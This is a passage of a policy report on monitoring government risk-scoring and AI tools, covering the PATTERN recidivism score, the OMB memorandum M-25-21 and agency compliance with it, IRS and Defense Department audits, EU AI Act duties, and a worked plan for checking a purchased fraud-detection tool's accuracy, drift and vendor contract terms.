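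Adjusting scores by race would work better. Subtracting about six points from Black women's general scores would have closed their gap in the 2014–15 group. But treating prisoners differently by race raises problems under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, and the reviewers advised the department to consult experts and other interested parties before choosing a method. That caution was reasonable in 2021 but less convincing by 2024, when the gap for Black men had roughly doubled since the 2017 releases.

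In April 2022 the attorney general reduced the effect of the differences by raising the top of the low-risk range on the general scale from 32 to 39 points for men and from 34 to 38 for women. The department wanted to let more people earn the extra credit and to reduce racial disparities while still protecting the public.

The new threshold helped many prisoners. Under the old one, 43% of the men released in 2017 were rated minimum or low risk on the general scale, compared with 52% of the men released in 2018 under the new one. Among Black men who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated medium or high risk fell from 50% to 39%. Among white men who did not reoffend, it fell from 24% to 19%. But the share of men in the lower-risk group who reoffended rose from 23% to 29%. The department acknowledged that the scores themselves were still as badly calibrated as before.

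Critics wanted larger changes. In September 2022 the department consulted civil-liberties groups, defence lawyers, academics and others. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary, they urged the department to consider counting convictions instead of arrests, giving less weight to old offences and including more factors that prisoners can change. They also asked for more transparency and questioned whether PATTERN should count prison misconduct in several different ways.

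The argument about arrests is the strongest of these, because the arrest of an innocent person counts as a failure and trains the model to predict more such arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions. A year later the department could not say when the data would be ready. Switching to convictions might not close the gap, since prosecutors and courts can also treat groups differently.

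The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible". The fourth review calls these disparities its "leading concern" but sets no limit beyond which the department must stop using the score. The department kept using PATTERN, whereas Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot after its own correction failed.

### What a buyer of a commercial tool would lack

The legal duty made it hard for the department to skip the reviews or withhold bad results. But the reviews have not quite been yearly. The second came 11 months after the first, the third 15 months after the second, and the fourth 17 months after the third. The August 2024 review, which the Bureau of Prisons lists under *Review and Revalidation of the FSA Risk Assessment Tool*, appears to be the latest. Version 1.3 was in use when it came out.

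Most buyers aren't covered by such a law, but they could write a similar schedule into a contract. They could also hire outside reviewers and publish the results if the contract allowed it. The department chose and paid PATTERN's reviewers, so they were not fully independent. However, they reported unwelcome findings four times and published their work in an academic journal, where other researchers can challenge it (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*).

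A buyer would find it much harder to get the developer's code and training data. Without them, it could not have discovered that the developers had counted joining a course as finishing it. It would also have needed the scoring rules to recalculate the scores that staff had added up by hand, or to test a new version on people released years earlier. A buyer without those rules would have to ask the vendor to run those cases, or start saving scores and wait three years.

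Differences between racial groups are easier to find, because the analysis needs only scores, race and later arrests. Outsiders have done this analysis on COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its false alarm rates differed by race. Other researchers replied that Black and white people with the same score reoffended at similar rates. As in Amsterdam, two measures of fairness led to different conclusions, so a buyer should decide which matters more before seeing the results.

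## The US federal rule that requires monitoring, and who was ready for it

A law written specifically for the PATTERN score requires its yearly tests. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on using AI, requires US federal agencies to monitor most other AI that they use in important decisions. Its companion, M-25-22, sets the rules for purchasing. Russell Vought signed M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, giving agencies 365 days to comply or stop using the tools. At the deadline, some agencies said they had complied, some had decided that the rule did not cover their tools, and several had published no update.

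### What the memorandum requires

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its strictest rules to high-impact AI. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, their access to things such as housing, credit and public services, or important public assets. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, detecting weapons, predicting reoffending, diagnosing patients and detecting fraud in government services.

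A tool can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS even if a federal agency had run it. This is a serious gap because using bad rules can lead to as many false accusations as using a bad model.

An agency must do seven things for each high-impact use:

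1. Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool while it is in use.
4. Train the people who operate it.
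5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Monitoring means testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies must look for problems with performance and security, including possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. Their monitoring must be able to detect changes to the tool, its data or the way staff use it, which should cover vendor updates and drift. But OMB does not say how often to test, how accurate a tool must be or how to establish the correct answers to test it against. An agency could reread 20 flagged benefit claims once a year and argue that this was periodic review, but it would learn nothing about the frauds the tool had missed.

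If an agency cannot see a tool's code, model or training data before deployment, OMB still requires it to test the tool. The agency can send cases to the tool and observe the output, or give test data to the vendor and get back the results. The first method is safer because, as Goyal and colleagues found, false answers from a vendor can be hard to detect.

The impact assessment is harder to complete without the vendor's help, because it must summarise the data used to train the tool and explain why the data suit the tool's purpose. Many of the FactSheets that vendors filled in for state and local governments would not have contained enough information to do this.

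Agencies can use high-impact AI without following all seven practices in two cases. Each agency's chief AI officer, the official who leads its use of AI, can waive a practice for a particular tool if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical work. The officer must reconfirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilots of limited scale and duration must follow the practices only where practicable, and OMB sets no maximum scale or duration.

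If a high-impact use does not follow the practices and has no exemption, the agency must safely stop using the AI. The agency must also have a plan to suspend a tool that performs badly, and must stop using the tool if the agency cannot reduce the risk enough. These duties do not depend on a vendor's consent. Agencies mostly judge their own compliance, although OMB can ask for evidence. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an unmonitored tool could not use the memorandum to force the agency to act.

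### Less procedure than in 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. It required a human review at least once a year, with new tests under real conditions. M-25-21 combines the two categories and asks for "periodic" review without setting a minimum frequency.

It also drops two duties that applied to tools affecting rights. Agencies had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative. The duty to tell people was useful for monitoring as well as fairness, because someone who does not know AI was involved is less likely to report its mistakes.

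Most of the other safeguards remained in place. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the new memorandum kept a significant number of the old practices (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Agencies therefore had about two years to prepare rather than one.

Vought argues that needless rules delay AI that could improve public services and save money. He told agencies to match their safeguards to the risk, set as few requirements as they need for trustworthy use, and let officials responsible for a programme's results accept its risks. This is reasonable, because a long impact assessment for a tool that tidies mailing lists protects hardly anyone and takes up the time of experts who could be checking a fraud model. The person who runs a benefits programme may also understand its risks better than a central committee.

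But the yearly review was one of the more useful procedures, and a tool can get much worse in a year. Officials may also pay more attention to the call for speed than to the safeguards. FedScoop reported that VA's inspectors thought this had happened with the chatbots.

### Where agencies stood on 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and checked their inventories of AI uses. The table gives the main results.

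| Agency | What it reported or published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, with all the practices in place | Nothing reported |
| VA | Answers to the compliance questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses | Nothing reported |
| NASA | One high-impact use, which it said had proper guardrails | Finished monitoring protocols and an independent review |
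| State | Two high-impact uses, after retiring a third | Some of the practices, including information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use, after reclassifying another | Some of the practices |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact | The practices no longer applied to these two |
| General Services Administration | No uses ended for non-compliance | Risk levels for its uses |
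| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply and no updated inventory | Any public evidence of compliance |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses.

These results are mostly the agencies' own accounts of their compliance. A completed inventory entry does not show that the monitoring would catch a failure. NASA's spokesperson said its tool had the right guardrails, although the agency's inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished. VA had answered the questions for all 90 deployed uses in its high-impact category, but its chatbots were outside that category.

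The deadline seems to have made some agencies act. VA retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. It is unclear whether any of these tools had been making mistakes.

The agencies that published nothing may have done the work without reporting it. But Homeland Security's silence is especially concerning because its agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and match them against a biometric database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline in advance.

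The Department of Agriculture's inspector general made a more independent check. MeriTalk reported that the inspectors found the department had missed the deadline for putting the minimum practices in place for its critical AI systems, and had prioritized AI adoption over cybersecurity and governance. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends that the department continually update its inventory and assess each AI tool's risks before allowing it on the network.

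### How reclassification removes the duty to monitor

The Department of Energy reclassified two tools, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a system for managing records. Once a tool is no longer classified as high-impact, the agency can keep using it without following the seven practices.

Some of these decisions may be right. An employee who uses Copilot to shorten an email is not making a high-impact decision, and requiring an appeals process for that would be wasteful. But the same procedure can exempt a tool that affects thousands of people.

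Suppose a federal agency used the fraud model from the earlier example, which flags 850 honest people a month. Fraud detection is on the list of uses that agencies presume to be high-impact. An official could write to the chief AI officer that caseworkers investigate every flag and make their own decisions, so the score is not a principal basis for any of them. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. If the officer agreed, the agency would publish a summary of its reasoning and the memorandum would no longer require it to monitor the tool, even though the model would still flag 850 honest people a month.

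The chief AI officer can reverse such a decision at any time. The IRS's own policy also provides for reviewing these decisions and overriding them when necessary. But OMB also expects chief AI officers to promote AI use, so they may not want to reject a reclassification that would let a popular tool continue with less work.

A good test would be how often staff disagree with the tool. If caseworkers spend two minutes on each case and accept 95% of the flags, the score is probably a principal basis for their decisions, even if the official form says otherwise. The high acceptance rate could also mean that the tool is accurate, so the agency would need a control group like DWP's. Under this test, an agency would have to monitor a tool at least briefly before reclassifying it.

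Reclassification is also less trouble than a waiver, which the officer has to renew every year. FedScoop found almost no waivers. The Department of Energy had one that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool did not need the waiver because the department had not classed it as high-impact.

### The tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a useful test of readiness because two sets of auditors examined its AI in 2026. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, directly examined its compliance with M-25-21. Targeted News Service lists the audit as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, dated 24 September 2026.

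Only one of five IRS uses of AI had documents describing its testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents at all, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). Managers said staff had checked whether the data were good enough and suitable for each use, but they had not made it a priority to record the checks or agree on a standard method.

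Five uses are too few to show how common missing documents are across the IRS, but the gaps would make later monitoring difficult. Suppose a data scientist found that 4% of a model's training records had the wrong income and decided that this was acceptable. If they left without recording the figure, a colleague who found 9% two years later would not know that the data had gotten worse. The IRS had the information and failed to keep it, as FEMA did with its storm-damage model.

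The IRS had also not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It promised that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact tools it was already using. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using any of these tools that had neither an assessment nor a waiver in April, unless they were exempt pilots. The agency agreed with the auditors' recommendations and said it had already introduced standard checks on data quality.

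The second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found omissions and delays in the IRS's inventory. The IRS listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The inventory left out several AI tools that officials said contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. Another tool, meant to identify employees or other users who might threaten IRS systems, was not listed until about two and a half years after work on it began. Officials said such delays happened partly because the definition of what to include kept changing. Omissions and delays matter because the chief AI officer has to know a tool exists to classify it and make sure that someone is monitoring it.

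The IRS was also losing the people who could do this work. The research unit responsible for the inventory told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked full-time or part-time on AI. The unit estimated that it had spent more than $28 million on AI in fiscal year 2025 and would spend $32 million the next year. IRS officials planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills they needed or how to replace those they had lost.

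Staff cuts outside the AI teams can also make monitoring harder. FedScoop reported that an IRS official told GAO a model for choosing tax returns to audit might be shelved because the agency could have too few people to carry out the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would produce less data for training models. Audits are also the main source of ground truth, since the IRS often cannot tell whether a return was wrong until someone examines it.

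Suppose half of the returns a model flags are wrong. If auditors check 400 flagged returns, the measured precision will usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure. If they can check only 100, the margin is about ten points, and a real fall in precision from 50% to 42% would be hard to distinguish from chance, even if the IRS had all the training data.

### The Defense Department

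M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. It directs agencies to other policies for those systems, including the Defense Department's own Responsible AI guidance. The department also does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses, so journalists cannot check its progress as they did for the other agencies.

The department describes Responsible AI as a way to make its systems safe and trustworthy so that it can adopt them faster. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report from October 2026, a central office led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

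GAO surveyed ten of these services and agencies between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI use. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the tool's output after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their office had identified no operational risks from the tool.

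The three unsure respondents may have been working on tools still far from deployment, so their answers do not show that those tools will go unmonitored. The seven positive answers show only that respondents expected monitoring. GAO also cautioned that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The survey is still worrying, because a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor a tool has probably not set aside staff or saved a baseline for monitoring.

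The central office had too few people to give these teams much help. Its Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office was restructuring, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven. The services may still have been monitoring their own tools, since the central division mainly provides guidance and support.

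The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four of the services and agencies told GAO they had problems in that period that working together could have helped solve. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

The survey also gave some direct evidence that agencies know too little about their vendors' models. An Air Force response said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. The Marine Corps had a more practical problem, because the department's tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems.

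GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, but a similar earlier recommendation, that it set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, was still open in 2026. The department had told GAO that it needed more money to carry out the earlier recommendation fully. According to another GAO report, VA has also named hiring and training AI staff and complying with federal AI policy among its challenges.

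### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act divides the duty to monitor high-risk AI between the organisation that uses a tool (the deployer) and the company that supplies it (the provider). Under Article 26, an agency that uses a high-risk tool must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

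Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, including data that deployers supply. A US agency has to negotiate for this monitoring in its contract, while a European agency could start from the vendor's existing legal duty. That duty does not cover police forces' sensitive operational data.

The European approach has its own weaknesses. Agencies base their monitoring on the vendor's instructions, so vague instructions make failures harder to find. The vendor also makes the first judgement about whether its own tool is high-risk. Under the Act, it can decide that a tool in a listed high-risk area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the tool profiles people. In the United States, the agency decides whether its use of a tool is high-impact.

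Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties were to apply to high-risk uses such as policing and public benefits from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Agencies should confirm the current timetable before relying on a vendor's duties under Article 72.

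## How an agency can monitor a purchased tool and act on what it finds

M-25-21 requires US agencies to monitor high-impact AI, but OMB does not tell them how many cases to check or what result should make them stop. An agency that buys a tool can settle both questions itself with a nine-step programme:

1. Build a private test set of past cases.
2. Log every case the tool handles.
3. Check a random sample, including cases the tool passed.
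4. Compare current cases with a baseline to detect drift.
5. Retest the tool after each vendor update.
6. Collect incident reports.
7. Fix limits in advance for acceptable performance.
8. Name an official who can suspend the tool.
9. Find and help the people a fault has affected.

The agency should plan all nine before it signs the contract, because most of them depend on something the vendor has to provide. In an invented example, a benefits agency buys a tool that screens 10,000 claims a month for fraud. The tool flags 500 claims, and investigators confirm fraud in 200 of those.

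### A private test set and a log

The agency could build its test set by picking 2,000 old claims at random and having investigators determine whether each was fraudulent. If it used only claims that somebody had once suspected, the set would contain far too high a share of fraudulent claims, as Amsterdam's training data did.

A random set will include few people from small groups. If 6% of claimants are self-employed, the set contains about 120 of them, and a measured false alarm rate of 10% could be off by about five percentage points either way. Adding another 300 self-employed claims would cut that margin to about three points. The agency should leave these extra claims out when it calculates the overall error rates.

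The log should have a line for every claim, including those the tool did not flag. Each line should give the date, the tool's version, the score, the threshold, the caseworker's decision and any later correction. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, describes GAO's framework for AI, which separates the performance of a component from that of the whole system. Here, the score is a component, and the system includes the caseworker who acts on it. The log should cover both, since caseworkers may catch many of the tool's errors or add their own.

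A tool may run on several computers, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to combine logs from different parts of a system. The agency can make this easier by attaching the same claim number to the records in its own case system and on the vendor's server. It should keep the log until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed, which may take much longer than the six-month minimum in EU law.

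### Counting the frauds the tool missed

Investigators check all 500 flagged claims and find that 200 are fraudulent, so the tool's precision is 40%. To estimate how many frauds the tool missed, the agency picks 400 of the 9,500 unflagged claims at random, investigates them just as thoroughly, and finds 8 frauds, or 2%. If 2% of all the unflagged claims are fraudulent, the tool missed about 190 frauds. It therefore caught 200 of about 390, a recall of about 51%.

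| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not flagged | about 190 | about 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | about 390 | about 9,610 | 10,000 |

Eight is a small number, and a different random 400 might have contained 5 frauds or 12. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share that allows for this. If p is the share found in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are:

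(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 8 frauds in 400 claims, the range is 1.0% to 3.9%. The tool therefore missed between about 97 and 370 frauds, and its recall is between 35% and 67%. The next table shows what the agency would learn from smaller and larger samples if 2% of the claims in each were fraudulent.

| Unflagged claims checked | Frauds found | Range for total misses | Range for recall |
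|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 52 to 665 | 23% to 79% |
| 400 | 8 | 97 to 370 | 35% to 67% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 135 to 267 | 43% to 60% |

Reviewing 1,600 claims instead of 400 cuts the range for recall roughly in half. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how the agency would use the result. If it would stop using the tool only when recall fell below 30%, a sample of 400 is enough, because the whole range is above 30%. If its minimum were 45%, even 1,600 claims would not be enough to tell whether the tool met it.

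Larger samples also make it easier to notice a change. If staff found 8 frauds one month and 16 the next, the miss rate might have doubled, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the rate hadn't changed. The agency could combine four monthly samples of 400 claims to get the precision of a sample of 1,600. But if the tool got worse during those months, the combined figure would partly hide it.

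The agency should not judge the tool by accuracy alone (the share of all claims it gets right). The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), from the group of state and local governments behind the FactSheets, gives 85% to 100% as a generally good range for accuracy. The tool in the example scores about 95%, but a tool that flagged nobody would score about 96%, because only 390 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent.

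The same guide gives 70% to 100% as a good range for both precision and recall, but warns that these ranges vary with the use. The tool falls well short on both. It may still be worth having, because it finds 200 frauds, while picking 500 claims at random would find about 20. Australia's technical standard for government AI, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 12*, requires agencies to select metrics suited to the system and advises combining several, because a single metric can create false confidence.

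### Drift, and the trouble with a first-month baseline

Random checks take time, so the agency also needs a quick way to notice that its claims have changed. The population stability index compares the share of claims in each score band with the share in a baseline period. The agency calculates (a − e) × ln(a/e) for each band, where a is the current share, e is the baseline share and ln is the natural logarithm, and then adds up the results.

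| Score band | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. This result would pass under that rule, even though the number of people with high scores has risen by half. An agency whose staff investigate high scores would probably want to know about that increase, so it should choose its own limit.

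The agency should also consider how many claims it is comparing. An index of 0.063 or higher is extremely unlikely to occur by chance with 10,000 claims in each period, but would occur about one time in five with only 100.

An agency can easily take its baseline from the first month of use, because it already has those scores. But it then can't detect a mismatch with the training data that was there from the start. Suppose that 70% of the vendor's training cases scored low, 20% middle and 10% high, while the agency's claims split 50/30/20 every month. The index would be zero with the first month as the baseline, but about 0.18 with the training data as the baseline.

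A difference of that size is a reason for the agency to look harder at the results of the private test set, but it doesn't prove that the tool is inaccurate, since the tool may still work well on the agency's claims. The agency needs only three percentages from the vendor to make the comparison, not the training records. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* already asks vendors how they trained the system and on what data, and an agency could add a request for these percentages.

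Like any comparison of inputs, the index misses changes in the right answers, so the agency still needs the random sample.

### Retesting after each update

When the vendor releases a new version, the agency should run the private test set through both versions before switching. It can then review the claims where their results differ. Suppose only the old version is right on 40 claims, and only the new one is right on 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 70. The agency should therefore ask the vendor for an explanation before accepting the update, even though the new version's overall accuracy is only one percentage point lower.

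A vendor may also change a tool without announcing it. A scoring model normally gives the same claim the same score every time, so the agency could submit the same 50 made-up claims every week and check whether any score changes. This costs almost nothing and does not expose the private test set. It works less well for chatbots, which can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed them.

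### A graded question set for chatbots

To monitor a chatbot, an agency needs a fixed set of questions with answers that experts have agreed on. If the benefits agency also bought a chatbot to explain its rules, it could write 200 questions, drawing on ones that claimants have asked. Some should have vague wording or a false assumption, as real questions often do. Two benefits specialists would grade each answer independently, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced it, and then discuss any disagreements.

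The GovAI Coalition suggests measuring whether the statements in an answer are accurate and whether the answer is relevant to the question. Graders should also record how much harm a wrong answer could do. Wrongly telling someone that they cannot appeal could cause them to lose their benefits, which is much worse than giving them the wrong office hours. Reading level also matters. San José requires public communications to be at or below an eighth-grade level, or a third-grade level in emergencies.

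If 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, the error rate is 6%, with a 95% range of about 3.5% to 10%. The agency should ask each question several times, because the chatbot may get it right once and wrong the next time. It should keep most of the questions the same so that it can compare versions, but replace some each year in case the vendor has tuned the chatbot to them. Someone also has to update the expected answers when the rules change.

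Grading is slow, so an agency may want to use another AI model as the grader. This is reasonable if specialists regrade a random share of the answers and the agency measures how often they disagree with the AI grader.

### Incident reports

A test set covers only the problems its writers anticipated. Staff and claimants will come across others, so they need somewhere to report them, and the agency needs someone to read the reports. The City of San José publishes a plan in which a named team lead decides whether a reported problem needs a formal response. Its staff must report events such as falling accuracy, suspected bias, failed human oversight and suspected harm. The benefits agency should add successful appeals to that list, because they are a steady source of independently checked decisions.

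Reports help an agency discover new kinds of failure, but they are a poor way to count failures. An attendee at NIST's workshops warned Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The agency should use reports to decide what to investigate and random samples to estimate how common a problem is.

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* sets a useful deadline: the system's owner, a data governance officer, IT security staff and a lawyer must assess and contain an incident within four hours. They record how many people's personal information was affected, which system was involved and what caused the problem. An agency using this template for a fraud-detection tool should also count the decisions affected, since a tool can wrongly accuse hundreds of people without exposing anyone's data.

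### Limits, and an official who can enforce them

Attendees in Rao and colleagues' paper wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The benefits agency could address this by writing a short table before the tool goes live. The numbers here are examples, since the right ones depend on how much harm each error does.

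| Measure | Staff investigate if | The official suspends the tool if |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | It is below 35% in any month | It is below 25% in any month |
| Recall | The estimate is below 45% | The whole 95% range is below 40% |
| False alarm rate for any group | It is 1.5 times the rate for everyone else | It is twice that rate and chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Population stability index | It is above 0.05 | No limit, because the index does not measure errors |
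| Retest after an update | The new version does worse than chance would explain | The faulty version is live and the vendor cannot restore the old one |

The limits cover both false alarms and misses, unlike New York's standard for gunshot alerts, which counted only misses. They also allow for chance. If the tool's true precision stayed at 40%, its measured precision would fall below 35% (fewer than 175 correct flags out of 500) in only about one month in 100, so a month below 35% deserves attention.

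Agencies often leave this step unfinished. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), its plan for its own AI, commits two internal bodies to consider suspending or ending tools that miss cost, schedule or performance thresholds, but GAO is still developing those thresholds. The plan also requires the bodies only to consider suspension, which leaves room to argue for keeping a popular tool after it fails. A firmer rule would suspend the tool automatically unless the named official gave written reasons for keeping it.

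That official should not run the programme that benefits from the tool, and should have a deputy to cover holidays. Anyone who loosens a limit should have to record why and tell the agency's regulator or auditor. Without such a rule, an agency could quietly drop a limit as soon as it became inconvenient, as British police chiefs did with their higher face-matching threshold.

Suspension has drawbacks too. If the benefits agency switched off its tool and picked 500 claims at random instead, it would find about 180 fewer frauds a month. The official should therefore be able to choose a milder response, such as paying flagged claimants while investigators check their claims. That would protect honest claimants from delays and let the agency keep using the flags.

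### Finding the people a fault affected

Suppose an update makes the tool treat a blank employer field as suspicious, and the agency notices two months later. By then, the tool has flagged 1,400 of 20,000 claims instead of the usual 1,000. Because the log includes version numbers, staff can list the affected claims and run them through the old version. They find 450 claims that only the new version flagged.

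Staff should reopen those 450 claims first, without waiting for appeals. They should restore any payments they stopped, cancel penalties and ask whether each claimant had other losses, such as a late-rent charge. They should also check the 50 claims that only the old version would have flagged, because some may be fraudulent claims that the tool missed.

The agency should set deadlines for this work in advance. Michigan took more than ten years to compensate people it had falsely accused of fraud. An agency could promise to contact everyone affected within 30 days and pay refunds within 60. Publishing how many people it has found, reached and repaid would make it harder for the agency to declare the problem solved as soon as the software works again.

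### What the contract has to provide

The next table lists what the benefits agency would need from its vendor.

| Step | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Private test set | Access to test every version before and after purchase; no keeping or training on the test cases |
| Logs | The agency owns the output and can export every score, with its date and version number |
| Random sampling | Scores for unflagged cases as well as flagged ones |
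| Drift checks | The share of training cases in each score band, and a description of where the data came from |
| Updates | Advance notice, time to test, and a right to refuse the update or return to the old version |
| Incident reports | A deadline for reporting faults, including ones that other customers have found |
| Limits | Agreed measures of both kinds of error, and a deadline for fixing a breach |
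| Suspension | A right to pause use without penalty and to end the contract for poor performance |
| People affected | Old versions kept available, help with rerunning past cases, and access to logs after the contract ends |
| Chatbot question set | Notice when the underlying model changes, even if another company supplies it |

Agencies can adapt these terms from existing documents. The GovAI Coalition offers a template vendor agreement that others may edit and adopt. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a contract checklist, is especially strong on updates, calling for notice of any system change, revalidation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that change the tool's risks. It also includes vendor liability for errors and a right to end the contract for poor performance or concerns about people's rights.

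IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering body IEEE (2025), takes buyers through defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors, negotiating the contract and monitoring it, according to its abstract. It has 177 pages and costs $179. A small agency with no experience of buying AI would probably benefit most from the standard, but it will still need the templates for the wording of contract clauses.

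The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI cover monitoring and audits but not payment or liability, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the light version also has no default terms on corrective action or audits. An agency that used that version unchanged could find a fault and have no agreed way to get it fixed.

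Another gap is AI that the agency did not know it was getting. OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, does not apply to AI that a contractor uses incidentally while doing other work. California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* require contractors to report previously undisclosed generative AI when it could significantly affect the court or the contract, and to stop providing it if the court tells them to.

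Contract terms are only useful if someone enforces them. The Federation of American Scientists found that neither Michigan's $52 million contract for MiDAS nor the contract for its replacement had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Such terms might have revealed the errors early, as the federation argues. But Michigan's agency could already see that judges were rejecting most of its fraud findings on appeal, so an audit would have helped only if an official had been obliged to act on it.

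### Staff, hours and shared testing

Most of the work in this programme is investigating claims, not analysing data. The figures in the table are rough guesses, including the hour an investigator needs for each claim.

| Task | Who does it | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating 400 unflagged claims | Investigators | 400 |
| Logs, drift checks and a monthly report | Data analyst | 25 |
| Retests, averaged over the year | Data analyst | 10 |
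| Incidents and successful appeals | Senior caseworker | 15 |
| Contract, limits and decisions to suspend | Contract manager and named official | 10 |
| Total | | 460 |

That is about three full-time jobs. At $60 an hour, it would cost $27,600 a month, or $2.76 for each claim the tool screens. If the agency spread the 400 checks over three months instead of one, the cost would fall to about $11,600 a month, but the agency would take longer to notice a rise in misses.

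Building the test set would take another 2,300 hours at the start. An agency that cannot spare those hours could begin with 500 claims and add the ones it investigates each month. It would have to keep the random and flagged claims separate, because a mixture would overrepresent fraud.

The data analyst's salary is a small part of the budget, but the analyst may be the hardest person to hire, given the staff shortages auditors have found across federal agencies. Officials running a DHS cybersecurity tool told GAO that they relied on technical experts to oversee the vendor after the contract award, and that trouble getting access to these experts had delayed their work. A small agency could share an analyst with its neighbours, and agencies that use the same tool could share test cases. If ten cities each wrote and graded 20 questions for the same chatbot and pooled them, each city would have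 200, although it would still need its own answers to questions about local rules.

The analyst can share the work with other staff. The GovAI Coalition's starter guide gives the AI policy template to leaders, the vendor agreement template to procurement and legal staff, and the incident plan template to cybersecurity staff. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology* stresses that procurement, project and technology teams need to keep working together after the purchase. It also warns that someone can easily start a new report or monitoring service without realising what it will cost.

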